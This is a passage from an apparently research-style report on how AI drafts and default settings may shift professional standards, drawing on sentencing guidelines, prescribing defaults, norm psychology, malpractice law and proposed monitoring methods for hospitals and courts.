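These percentages understate how much the ranges still mattered. Suppose the range for a robbery is 50 to 60 months and a judge always sentences ten months below the bottom. All her sentences fall outside the range, but if the Commission raised the range by a year, her sentences would probably rise by a year too.

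We can learn more about how far each judge relied on the default by comparing judges. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to their sentencing judges. Many courts assign cases at random, so judges in the same courthouse should receive a similar mix of cases over time. If their average sentences differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the judges.

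Yang found that these differences had doubled. A defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average could expect about 2.8 extra months in prison before 2005 and about 5.9 after the 2007 rulings. The law professor Ryan Scott, in a study of Massachusetts summarised in *Federal Sentencing after Booker on SCOTUS Blog* (2010), also found that the judge's effect on the sentence had more than doubled. Defenders of the advisory system, such as Amy Baron-Evans, an adviser to public defenders, dispute that such figures justify tighter rules and point out that the mandatory guidelines also produced disparities.

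Yang found that judges who joined the bench after 2005 appeared less anchored to the guidelines than colleagues who had sentenced people under the mandatory rules, even though both groups now had the same ranges and the same freedom to depart from them. Years under the mandatory system seem to have given the earlier judges a sense of the right sentence that persisted after the ruling.

This is the best evidence from any of the three histories that a default can become part of how professionals judge. It is more striking because inexperienced doctors tended to rely more on an AI's suggestions than veterans did, while the new judges relied less on the ranges. But judges were not randomly assigned to the two eras. Different presidents and Senates had chosen them, and Yang found that judges' party and sex were also related to how much they used their new discretion. Some of the newcomers may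 have arrived with different views of punishment. Even if the comparison is sound, it concerns a rule that judges had been obliged to follow for up to 18 years, with appeal courts checking, and no pill count or AI draft has had that kind of backing.

*Free at Last?*, a later paper by Yang (2015), notes that rulings after *Booker* gave judges still more discretion by reducing scrutiny on appeal. Judges may therefore have gradually departed from the guidelines more often both because old habits faded and because departures became less likely to be overturned. The within-range figures can't separate these two causes.

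### What the lasting cases had in common

| Case | Did the default stay? | What did it take to depart? | Habits beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower pill default | Yes | Typing another number | Varied | Lasted at least 18 months |
| Platelet test no longer preselected | No | Nothing | Test rarely ordered | Effect gone |
| 20-tablet default removed | No | Nothing | Partly formed under the default | Mostly smaller prescriptions, but 20 still common |
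| Kentucky risk score | Yes | A brief reason | Money bail well established | More than half gone within five years |
| Sentencing ranges after 2005 | Yes, as advice | A reason, with lenient review | Formed under mandatory ranges | Slow loosening, more among new judges |

The evidence is clearest that a default's effect depends on whether the default stays in place, because hospitals have switched defaults on and off while changing little else. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a 2023 review, found three studies of changed defaults with at least a year of data, and all three reported lasting effects. But Kentucky's experience shows that keeping a default in place isn't enough to make its effect last.

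How hard it is to depart from a default or score explains less than one might expect about how long its influence lasts. Changing a pill count takes seconds and needs no explanation, yet the pill defaults kept their influence. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing, but most of the initial change in their decisions disappeared anyway. Requiring a reason for departing from a score or default may preserve its influence only if someone reads the reason and can object. Before 2005, an appeals court could overturn a federal sentence that departed from the guideline range without good grounds, whereas a Kentucky judge could satisfy the law with a few words.

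Earlier habits fit the pattern better. Under Kentucky's law, judges were supposed to stop doing something they had done for years and believed in. Most doctors had no firm view that a patient needed 20 tablets rather than 12, so they had little reason to resist the default. When the federal ranges became advisory, judges were already in the habit of following them, and that habit helped keep the default in place.

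This would also explain why newcomers may either follow a default or depart from it. People without habits pick them up from their surroundings. For a surgical trainee in Memphis, those surroundings may have included a default of 20, while a judge appointed in 2008 had an advisory range and colleagues who increasingly departed from it. With so few cases, though, this is an untested interpretation of history. Bail, sentencing and pain relief also differ in their stakes, in who gets blamed for a mistake, and in what else was changing at the time.

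### How AI drafts differ from a number in a box

An AI draft should be harder to depart from than a default pill count because it takes more effort to replace. The default is also harder to identify. A judge could look up the sentencing range and calculate exactly how far she had departed from it, but a doctor reading a fluent note has no similar way to measure that it contains half as many hedges as she would have used.

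A default pill count is also easy to learn because it is the same every time. An AI's drafts vary from patient to patient, so a doctor can learn only what they have in common. The medical students who copied an AI's mistaken threshold did learn such a pattern, but the samples they saw varied in only one way. Real notes vary in hundreds of ways, which could keep people from learning a pattern, or from noticing that they have learned it.

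The Connecticut hospitals kept their default at 12 for years, and the federal ranges lasted through several presidencies, but a hospital's drafting system might change its underlying model several times in the same period. If one version hedges more than its predecessor and the next hedges less, doctors' habits might never settle, much as the Californian prescribers followed a default that kept moving. If successive versions share a tendency, such as confident wording, updates would not interrupt it. Doctors may not notice either way, given that 16 surgeons missed a drop from 30 doses to 12.

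For experienced professionals, the nearest precedent may be Kentucky, where judges with firm habits changed their practice at first and then mostly returned to it. A trainee who has never written a note without an AI draft has no earlier habits to return to. She is more like the judges who learned to sentence under the mandatory ranges, although no court has told her that the draft is right.

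## How does a common practice become an accepted or required one?

A trainee who has always worked from AI drafts may come to think the wording of those drafts is right, even if no one has told her so. In experiments, people judge behaviour more leniently when they believe it is common, and also assume that others approve of it. But these effects are often small. In classic laboratory studies, an arbitrary norm died out within a few generations of participants. An AI default may last longer because it can stay in place after the people who first used it have left. Hospitals and courts may also start to require practices that the default has made common.

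### From common to acceptable

The word "normal" mixes what people do with what they ought to do. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television watched per day. Some participants estimated the average amount, some gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave the normal amount. For television, the first group put the average at four hours, while the last group said about three hours was normal. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 70% of the quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance.

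In a statistical model of these answers, when the average was 10% higher and the ideal was the same, the amount people considered normal was about 7% higher. If this also held for lawyers checking citations, and AI halved the average time they spent on it, the time they considered normal would fall by nearly 40%, even if their ideal didn't change. This figure is only illustrative, because the model compares 20 different quantities and doesn't follow one judgement as practice changes.

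In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) asked 2,671 participants across six studies how much others approved of a behaviour and how moral it was. They then told participants that either 80% or 20% of people did it, and asked again. Ratings rose after participants heard the 80% figure and fell by a smaller amount after they heard the 20% figure.

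People changed their beliefs about what others consider moral more than they changed their own moral views. A doctor who learns that most colleagues sign unhedged drafts might therefore keep her own opinion but expect less criticism if she does the same. That could be enough to weaken the norm, since in Bicchieri's account, a social norm depends partly on what people believe others expect of them.

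The figures also changed judgements about fairness and convention more than judgements about harm. A profession's views on good style may therefore shift more easily than its views on what endangers patients. Doctors could see hedging as a matter of either style or safety. A doctor who thinks of "likely" as a stylistic habit has little reason to defend it, but one who has seen a colleague read "has pneumonia" and stop looking for other diagnoses may consider the word a safety measure.

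Common behaviour also attracts less punishment. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments on altruistic and selfish behaviour. Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) explains that participants watched a game in which players could keep money or invest it for the group's benefit. Participants judged each choice more moral and less deserving of a fine when most players made it, although they always judged generosity better than selfishness. Their willingness to pay to punish selfishness also depended on how common it was.

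If professionals respond in the same way, a practice would gradually lose its critics as it spread. A senior doctor who used to correct every unhedged diagnosis might give up once most trainees wrote that way, and later trainees would never learn that anyone had objected. In computer simulations, Lindstrom and colleagues found that groups whose members judge behavior by how common it is can have stable norms that suddenly change. A profession's standards might therefore look steady for years while its members' practice was changing.

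Surveys find the same link between how common a behaviour is and how acceptable people find it, but they can't show whether being common makes a behaviour acceptable or the reverse. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.84 between how common and how appropriate people thought 150 everyday behaviours were. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* reports a similar association for questionable acts, such as cheating on taxes, among more than 35,000 Europeans.

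People also mix up in memory what others do and what others approve of, according to Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2023). A lawyer who says that "everyone thinks it's fine" to file lightly checked AI drafts may only be remembering that everyone does it.

Norms also change for reasons other than how common a practice is. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) tests a rival theory, that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty drive moral change. If that theory is right, an AI default that visibly harmed clients could become very common without becoming accepted.

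### Getting used to a fault

Seeing the same fault repeatedly may also make it seem less serious, even if people don't think it is common. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) found, across seven experiments with 3,301 participants, that people judged wrongdoing less harshly if they had read the same description of it before. Repetition seemed to dull their emotional reaction. The effect disappeared when Effron told people to base their judgements on reason instead of emotion.

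The effect also occurs outside the laboratory, but it is tiny. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, by Pillai, Fazio and Effron, describes a study in which 607 people received text messages with headlines about corporate wrongdoing over 15 days. They then rated how unethical the acts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 79.4 for repeated wrongdoings and 80.9 for new ones. More repetitions generally made people more lenient. Vanderbilt University (2023) reports that the less anger people felt, the less unethical they judged the act.

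Few doctors get angry about a missing "likely", so repetition may have little emotion to dull. Professionals also often judge work against a checklist or guideline, which is closer to the reasoned judgement that removed the effect. Emotional dulling seems more relevant to serious lapses, such as a lawyer inventing a source.

A fault can also become harder to recognise as a fault. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began calling some purple dots blue. Warning them didn't prevent this, nor did paying them to be consistent. In another experiment, people acted as members of a research ethics board and read 240 proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

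This suggests AI could make standards stricter. If drafting systems eliminated the worst notes, supervisors might start objecting to small flaws they used to ignore. But when Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people called fewer dots blue. By the same logic, if AI drafts made overconfident diagnoses more common, a supervisor might stop seeing the milder cases as overconfident.

Medical professionals may resist this kind of shift. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 21 of them, mostly laboratory technologists, to pick out abnormal white blood cells. Partway through, the share of abnormal cells dropped from half to a fifth. Without feedback, the professionals' decision thresholds did not change significantly. With feedback after each answer, they required more evidence to call a cell abnormal once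 abnormal cells became rare, the opposite of what happened with the dots. Untrained people showed the same pattern but changed more.

The study was too small to rule out a modest shift without feedback. Its task also had fairly clear right answers, and Lyu and colleagues note that the effect Levari found is more reliable where there is no clear standard. Deciding whether a note is overconfident seems more like judging a research proposal than identifying a cell.

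*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of a profession getting used to a fault. It describes how engineers at NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, though the design allowed for none. After finding some damage on an early flight, the engineers investigated, decided the remaining safety margin was sufficient, and kept flying. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted. In January 1986 the seals failed on a cold morning, and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

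Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers mostly followed the rules, recorded the damage and justified each decision. The night before the disaster, some of them objected to launching in the cold, but managers overruled them.

Successful flights were weak evidence that the damage was tolerable, though they seemed to confirm it. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle mission. If a fault destroys one flight in 50, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 62% (0.98²⁴). A law firm that stops checking AI-drafted citations might likewise file dozens of briefs before a judge finds a false citation, and take each uneventful filing as a sign that the checks were unnecessary.

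Vaughan's history explains how drift can happen, but not how often it does. She studied one organisation because it had a disaster, and many engineering teams accept small anomalies that never cause harm. NASA's engineers also knew about the damage and argued over it, whereas a doctor may accept an AI's usual wording without noticing that she has made a decision.

### Why an arbitrary norm died out in the laboratory

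In a dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move. People judging alone typically estimate that it moves about 4 inches. In a 1961 experiment on how traditions survive, Jacobs and Campbell put newcomers in groups with confederates who had agreed to say about 15 inches. They then replaced the members one at a time, first the confederates and then the people who had learned from them.

The newcomers adopted much of the exaggerated estimate and passed it on to people who had never met a confederate. But they also partly trusted their own eyes, so the estimates shrank as members were replaced. About four or five generations after the last confederate left, the group's estimates were close to those of people judging alone. MacNeil and Sherif (1976) found that more arbitrary norms decayed faster than less arbitrary ones.

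These results are the main evidence against lasting drift. If an AI's habits conflict with what professionals can see for themselves, later generations should gradually correct them. However, few AI habits are as arbitrary as reporting 15 inches of movement after seeing 4. Doctors wrote "has pneumonia" long before AI, so a default that makes the phrase more common might decay slowly.

The AI default can also stay in place as the group's members change. In the 1961 experiment, newcomers eventually had only one another's estimates to learn from, but each new doctor in a hospital would learn from colleagues and also see the AI's drafts directly.

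A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that doctors originally write 8 hedges per note and the AI's drafts contain 4. Each cohort of trainees starts from the previous cohort's habits and moves 20% of the way from there to the default. After n cohorts, the share of the original gap that has closed is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

The last column of the table includes some resistance, such as criticism from patients or senior doctors. After each cohort moves towards the default, this resistance reverses a tenth of the total shift so far.

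| Cohorts | Gap closed | Hedges per note | Gap closed with resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7.2 | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 6.6 | 31% |
| 3 | 49% | 6.0 | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 5.3 | 52% |
| 10 | 89% | 4.4 | 62% |

Without resistance, five cohorts close about 67% of the gap to the default, although no cohort changes its habits by more than 0.8 hedges per note. With resistance, the profession never closes more than 64% of the gap.

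The 20% is invented, but the assumption that each cohort starts where the last one stopped is more important. If a textbook or a teacher who kept to the old standard first taught every trainee to write 8 hedges per note, each cohort would end up 20% of the way to the default and the drift would stop there. What trainees learn before they see the AI's drafts could therefore matter more than how strongly the drafts influence them.

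The time between cohorts matters too. Five cohorts take five years if trainees mainly copy people a year ahead of them, but 75 years if they copy consultants who trained 15 years earlier. No AI model is likely to remain in use anywhere near that long.

### What could stop the drift

Quick, accurate feedback on outcomes can correct a shift, but feedback can also mislead, as the shuttle's safe landings did. In the blood-cell experiment, professionals who had received feedback while abnormal cells were rare stayed cautious about calling cells abnormal when the feedback stopped and abnormal cells became common again. Their threshold showed no sign of adjusting over the next 120 images.

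*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, found that feedback made people's thresholds shift more when targets became rarer. Whether feedback improves those thresholds depends on which mistakes it reveals. A hospital that told radiologists about every false alarm but few missed cancers would probably teach them to miss more cancers.

Open disagreement may help people keep a standard even where there is no outcome to check. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often agreed with a group that gave obviously wrong answers about the length of a line. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along with the group only about a quarter as often. A single senior doctor who keeps correcting unhedged diagnoses might similarly help trainees keep the old standard. However, how much to hedge has no obviously right answer,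 and an AI's drafts appear even when she is absent.

Rival tools could help if they had different tendencies. If doctors usually wrote 8 hedges, and half of them began using drafts with 4 while the other half used drafts with 12, the average would stay at about 8. The two groups would come to write differently, and the disagreement might make doctors notice that they had a choice. Rival products built on the same model would help much less.

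### How institutions fix a practice in place

Once a practice is common, institutions may start to teach and enforce it. Liapis and Panagopoulos call the whole process "recursive semantic normalization". A model generates wordings, people select some, and the ones that stay in circulation become part of what later writers read and expect. This loop doesn't require retraining the model. If later models also learn from the changed texts, a second loop reinforces the first.

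In this model, people's standards change too, because familiar wording starts to seem appropriate. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this "normative feedback". It is the step from a descriptive norm to an injunctive one, and the experiments on commonness make it plausible. But the paper finds no systematic evidence that people already correct departures from AI-derived wording or write it into official guidance.

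AI can also preserve a practice that would otherwise have changed. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that when a model's suggestions match what people already write, word counts stay the same even though the AI now helps maintain them. Suppose a medical society decides that doctors should state the probability of a diagnosis as a number. A drafting system that keeps writing "likely" could slow the reform, and researchers looking for a change in wording would find none.

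Training is probably the most direct way for a common practice to become accepted. A junior doctor learns to write notes by reading her seniors' notes. If AI drafted those, she learns to write as the AI does from notes signed by colleagues she respects. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this "provenance laundering", because readers judge the wording by the person who seems to have written it. Even a trainee who is sceptical of AI drafts would have no reason to doubt her supervisor's note.

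A phrase one doctor writes in a note may go no further than that note, but a phrase in a hospital template or an examiner's model answer reaches everyone who uses it. Liapis and Panagopoulos draw on earlier research into why organisations become alike to describe three ways such wording could spread: authorities can impose it, organisations can copy one another when they are unsure what to write, and professional training can pass it on.

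Benchmarks based on colleagues' behaviour could turn a common practice into a required one without anyone deciding to. Suppose a hospital reviews any doctor whose notes contain over 25% more hedges than the department's average. When the average is 8 hedges per note, the limit is 10. After the five cohorts in the table, the average is 5.3 and the limit is about 6.6. A doctor who still writes 8, as everyone once did, would now be reviewed. A benchmark tied to patients' outcomes would not move in this way.

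An experiment on office work suggests that a practice may become excusable before it becomes expected. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in the UK to imagine being new at a consulting firm. In the scenario, they see that their manager or colleagues usually consult either an AI tool or a senior analyst, then choose one of the two for a report that disappoints the client. Participants rated how much they would regret the choice, from 1 to 5. The table combines the published averages for managers and colleagues, which did not differ significantly.

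| What others usually consult | Regret after using AI | Regret after asking the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Senior analyst | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| AI tool | 3.9 | 3.3 |

People regretted using AI less when it was the usual choice. But they regretted asking the analyst hardly any more when AI was the usual choice than when asking the analyst was. Common use seems to have given AI users an excuse without putting much blame on those who avoided it. Regret in an imagined scenario is only a rough guide to what colleagues would accept, and the study can't show what would happen after nearly everyone had used AI for years.

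### Custom and the legal standard of care

In negligence cases, courts decide whether someone took reasonable care, and they often look at what others in the same line of work do. A change in common practice can therefore change what the law requires. The extent of that change depends on whether a court treats custom as evidence of reasonable care or as the standard itself.

In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand nevertheless held the tugs' owner responsible, writing that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

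Under the ruling, a court could find that a whole profession had been careless in signing AI drafts without checking them, or too slow to adopt an AI that catches dangerous mistakes.

Courts have traditionally given doctors more protection. In the English case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient given no muscle relaxant suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court may reject such an opinion if it has no logical basis.

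Under the *Bolam* test, a practice can be defensible even if only a responsible minority of doctors accepts it. If a responsible group of radiologists came to accept brief checks of AI reports, a radiologist who checked them briefly would have a defence, but so would one who still read every scan in full. The test therefore makes it easier for a new practice to become acceptable than compulsory. It offers less protection against a bad practice, because the doctors who testify that the practice is proper may have picked up the same habits.

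Many American courts used to define a doctor's duty by customary practice, though some states have moved away from this. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. It defines reasonable care by what similar providers regard as competent, and allows that customary care may fall short. Restatements become law only where courts adopt them, but courts often rely on them.

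The restatement moves from a descriptive norm towards an injunctive one. This should help a doctor who departs from a careless but common practice. It will help less if expert witnesses, like the participants in the experiments on commonness, judge a practice to be competent partly because it is common.

Juries may also push doctors to follow AI advice before doing so is customary. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one. When it recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended the unusual treatment, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting the advice.

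In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

These results give radiologists a reason to act on the AI's warnings even when they disagree. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 99 false alarms gets no credit in court, because none of those patients sues. If she and her colleagues start ordering extra scans to protect themselves, the scans become customary, and expert witnesses may later describe them as the standard of care. But mock jurors answer alone after reading a short summary, while real juries hear experts from both sides and deliberate. Most malpractice claims also never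 reach a jury.

### When the change is an improvement

A profession sometimes needs its standards to shift, but whether a change is an improvement depends on what the standard is for. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who accepts speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, which is sensible because the best choice depends on what is available. But a radiologist should not start calling harmless spots tumours when tumours become rare.

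The most obvious test of a new practice is whether it improves outcomes. If notes with fewer hedges help the next doctor act sooner and don't cause her to overlook other diagnoses, the new style is better, however it arose. Hospitals could check this by giving doctors the same cases with both kinds of note. But outcomes aren't the only consideration. If a court resolved cases faster and more consistently by relying on AI drafts, people might still object that judges should work out the reasons for a sentence themselves.

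Professionals could also consider whether they endorse the change once they know how it came about. A surgeon may be glad to learn that a default has led her to prescribe fewer pills, while a lawyer may be embarrassed to learn that she has stopped checking citations. Their answers are useful, but the new practice may already have changed the standards they judge it by. It would help to ask patients, clients and professionals who have not used the AI as well, and to have everyone write down, before the AI is introduced, what they consider acceptable.

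A change that can be undone is easier to justify. Reversing a default takes minutes, but restoring a skill can take years and requires someone who can still teach it. A hospital that isn't sure whether its doctors should keep writing notes unaided could have some of them continue until it knows more. This precaution has drawbacks, and it may delay an improvement if the AI is clearly better. It is easiest to justify where systems fail without warning or the evidence of benefit is weak.

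A good standard also lets people depart from it when they have good reason. A doctor in a remote clinic may need to write more about her uncertainty than one in a teaching hospital, because the next person to read the note may have no specialist to ask. If both doctors work from the same AI drafts, their notes may become more alike and even improve on average, while the remote clinic loses warnings it needed. An average across all hospitals could easily hide that loss, because the remote clinic contributes few of the notes.

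## What monitoring could detect a shift in norms?

A hospital that wants to know whether AI drafts are changing its doctors' standards will probably look first at how often doctors accept the drafts, because the software already records this. If doctors left the draft's wording of the diagnosis unchanged in 60% of notes in the first year and 75% in the third, the AI may have become better at matching its wording to the evidence, leaving less to correct, or doctors may have started checking less. It's also possible that doctors read every draft as closely as before but no longer object to "has pneumonia" where they would once have added "likely".

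The acceptance rate can't distinguish between these explanations, and it can also miss a change. If the drafts became less cautious and doctors became more tolerant of that at the same pace, the rate would stay at 60%.

### Judging the same cases again

A better method is to give the hospital's doctors the same recorded consultations or scans every year, without AI, and compare their answers with those from earlier years. Because the cases stay the same, a changed caseload can't explain a difference in the answers.

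*Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study in which pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital used this method. They re-read skin samples from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnosis, and classified about a third of the growths once called atypical or dysplastic moles as melanomas. According to *Not Your Mother's Melanoma*, they rarely changed a melanoma to a benign diagnosis, and some reversed diagnoses they had made themselves. Random disagreement should have produced changes in both directions, so the pathologists' threshold for melanoma had probably fallen. The study dates from 2012, so AI drafts can't have caused the change.

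When different people re-read old cases, a difference between readers can look like a shift in norms. *Low-risk prostate lesions*, a review, includes an American study of biopsies from 1990–92 that had scored 6 on the Gleason scale, which measures how aggressive a prostate cancer looks. On re-reading in 2002–04, 171 of 454 (38%) received a higher score. But a single prostate specialist did all the re-reading and may always have scored more severely than the original pathologists. Having the same people judge the cases both times avoids this problem.

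Doctors may also remember the cases, so a hospital should mix them with new ones and leave long gaps between repeats. A fixed set gradually goes out of date. If a new treatment makes catching a disease early more important, doctors should lower their threshold, and their answers to the old cases will change for a good reason.

### How much judgement varies anyway

People often give different answers to the same case without any lasting change in their standards. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured this among 63 researchers at Duke University. Each rated seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI. The seventh, based on a recent paper in the researcher's field, was the same both times, and participants weren't told that an idea would be repeated.

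The repeated idea scored on average 0.44 points higher in the second round on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if everyone had repeated their first rating exactly, was only 0.59. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before they could confidently call it a real change.

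These results are much better evidence of inconsistency than of drift, despite the paper's title. Some people's ratings rose and others' fell, and the average change could easily be due to chance. With this much noise, a study would need about 200 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.44 points.

The repeated idea was still useful as a control. Before the second round, Zhang and colleagues had tuned an AI to each researcher's earlier ratings and used it to choose the new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the repeated idea's score rose by more than that. After subtracting each researcher's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16 (confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45), which shows no clear improvement. A hospital comparing two versions of a drafting system could likewise mix some old notes in with the new ones. It should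 use several, because a correction based on a single item is very noisy.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how much qualities such as originality and clarity contributed to the overall rating, and found no significant change. This measure would be worth tracking in a profession. For example, doctors could rate notes for clarity, caution and overall quality every year. If caution gradually stopped affecting the overall score, their idea of a good note would have changed, even if the average score had not.

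### What people would decide without the AI

The hospital can best detect carry-over and lost skill by scheduling regular sessions without the AI, using archived cases or real work. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) proposes that clinicians take an unaided test before they start using an AI, then periodically compare later results with their own baseline. Nobody has yet tested this conceptual framework.

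A doctor who does poorly when tested without a tool may have lost a skill, may never have developed it, or may be slow because she has organised her work around the tool. Greengrass suggests that the hospital could distinguish the first two causes by retraining doctors briefly and testing them again. People usually relearn a skill faster than they learn a new one, so a doctor who has lost the skill should recover it quickly.

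Another option is to ask the doctor for her answer just before she sees the AI's. This records her own judgement on real cases without depriving any patient of the AI. It also shows how often she abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. With a drafting system, she could enter a one-line diagnosis and how sure she is of it before the draft appears.

A doctor who has to record her own answer before seeing the AI's may enter a hasty guess because she knows the AI's answer is coming. Her guesses could then get worse over the years while her real ability stays the same. Answering first may also protect her from the AI's influence, so the measurement could prevent the change it is meant to detect. Asking for her answer in only one in 20 cases, chosen at random, would reduce both problems.

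### Changing the AI on purpose

None of these methods shows that the AI caused a change. Randomly varying the default would give the strongest evidence. A hospital group could randomly assign some departments drafts that hedge more and others drafts that hedge less. After six months, it could test all the doctors on the same cases without AI. If the departments then differed in how they wrote, the drafts would be the likely reason.

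Researchers should compare departments that each keep one version of the drafts for months. If the version changed from patient to patient, researchers could measure a draft's immediate influence on a doctor, but any lasting habit would reflect both versions. Doctors in the same department also copy one another, which would make differences between them harder to detect. Both versions have to be safe, so this design can only compare reasonable styles.

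Hospitals that are about to buy an AI system can introduce it at different sites in random order. The sites still waiting then show what would have happened without it, a comparison the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. But the comparison ends when the last site gets the system, so a one-year rollout can't reveal a shift that takes five years.

Model updates offer another chance to study causes. Suppose a hospital switches to a new version that hedges half as much as the old one. If signed notes change the week of the switch while unaided notes stay the same, doctors are leaving the AI's wording in place without adopting it in their own writing. If their unaided notes also hedge less over the next few months, they are probably picking up the habit. But an update usually changes many things at once, and the hospital may introduce new templates or training at the same time. Running the same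 old consultations through both versions would show how their drafts differ.

### Asking what is acceptable

Surveys are the most direct measure of injunctive norms, meaning what professionals think is acceptable. The same professionals should answer the same questions about specific acts each year. For example, a hospital could show doctors a note and ask whether the evidence in it justifies writing "has pneumonia" without a qualifier, and what they think most of their colleagues would say. Doctors' beliefs about their colleagues' views may change before their own views do.

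Asking doctors whether AI has changed their standards would be much less useful. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues argue that people are probably unaware of such drift, and the surgeons who had not noticed a new default pill count suggest the same.

People's survey answers may differ from what they do. A hospital could check by giving senior doctors a trainee's note that states a diagnosis without "likely", asking them to mark it up, and counting how many insert the word. A doctor who calls the unqualified diagnosis unacceptable in the survey but leaves it unchanged in the note is not enforcing the norm she says she holds.

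### Telling the explanations apart

Together, these measures can distinguish between explanations that look alike in routine records. The table shows what a hospital would expect to find if its radiologists started calling more scans abnormal.

| Explanation | Unaided answers to archived scans | Views on how much evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Laxer threshold | More disease caught, more false alarms | Probably more relaxed |
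| Lost skill | Less disease caught, more false alarms | Probably unchanged |
| More patients with disease | No change | No change |
| Following the AI without checking | No change | Unchanged, or more relaxed about checking |
| Better discrimination | More disease caught, no more false alarms | Probably unchanged |

As in the earlier example with d′, the archived set must include both normal and abnormal scans, and it should include some that the AI is known to get wrong. If radiologists who have used the AI repeat its particular mistakes when they work without it, but other radiologists don't, the AI is a much more likely cause than a new guideline or a general change in the profession.

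A real change may fit several rows. Radiologists might become better at recognising disease and also decide that catching it early is worth more false alarms. The archived scans can reveal the laxer threshold, but showing that the change is justified learning requires evidence from patients' outcomes, such as fewer late diagnoses without a large increase in needless procedures.

Researchers also have to allow for differences in how people use the AI. Doctors tend to seek more help with difficult cases, so those who use the AI most may later do worst simply because they see the hardest patients. Greengrass recommends adjusting for case difficulty and each doctor's earlier unaided results. Randomly assigning the AI would be more reliable where possible, because no measure of difficulty is perfect.

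### Why current experts are a poor reference

Someone has to decide the right answers to the archived cases. A panel of today's leading experts could do this, but they may have been using the same AI as the staff. If both groups' thresholds fell together, they would agree as often as before, and the hospital would conclude that nothing had changed.

Greater expertise doesn't solve this problem. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* reports that specialists in skin pathology give the same growths more serious diagnoses than general pathologists do, and that the specialists who see the most such growths give the most serious diagnoses. Experts may also disagree with one another. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a set of studies in which pathologists agreed only 50% of the time on cases at the border between a severely abnormal mole and an early melanoma.

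The patient's later outcome is usually a better reference. A follow-up test may show whether she had pneumonia, whatever anyone wrote at the time. But outcomes can mislead too. Once a surgeon removes a suspicious mole, nobody can learn whether it would have spread. And if only patients with suspicious scans get biopsies, the hospital learns far more about its false alarms than about the cancers it missed.

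Some professional judgements have no outcome to check. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that only another legal procedure can assess the result of a legal procedure. An appeal court can overturn a sentence, but its judges' norms may have shifted too.

The best reference for such judgements is a set of ratings from before the AI arrived. A court service could ask 30 judges to sentence 50 hypothetical offenders, then repeat the exercise with the same judges every two years. Comparing the rounds would show whether the standard had moved and in which direction, though not which sentences were right. The first round has to happen before the AI is in use, because no one can reconstruct the ratings afterwards.

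### How many decisions it takes

Suppose that doctors write the bare "has pneumonia" in 20% of uncertain cases, and a hospital wants to know if this has risen to 25%. By the usual convention, it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. The number of decisions it needs in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

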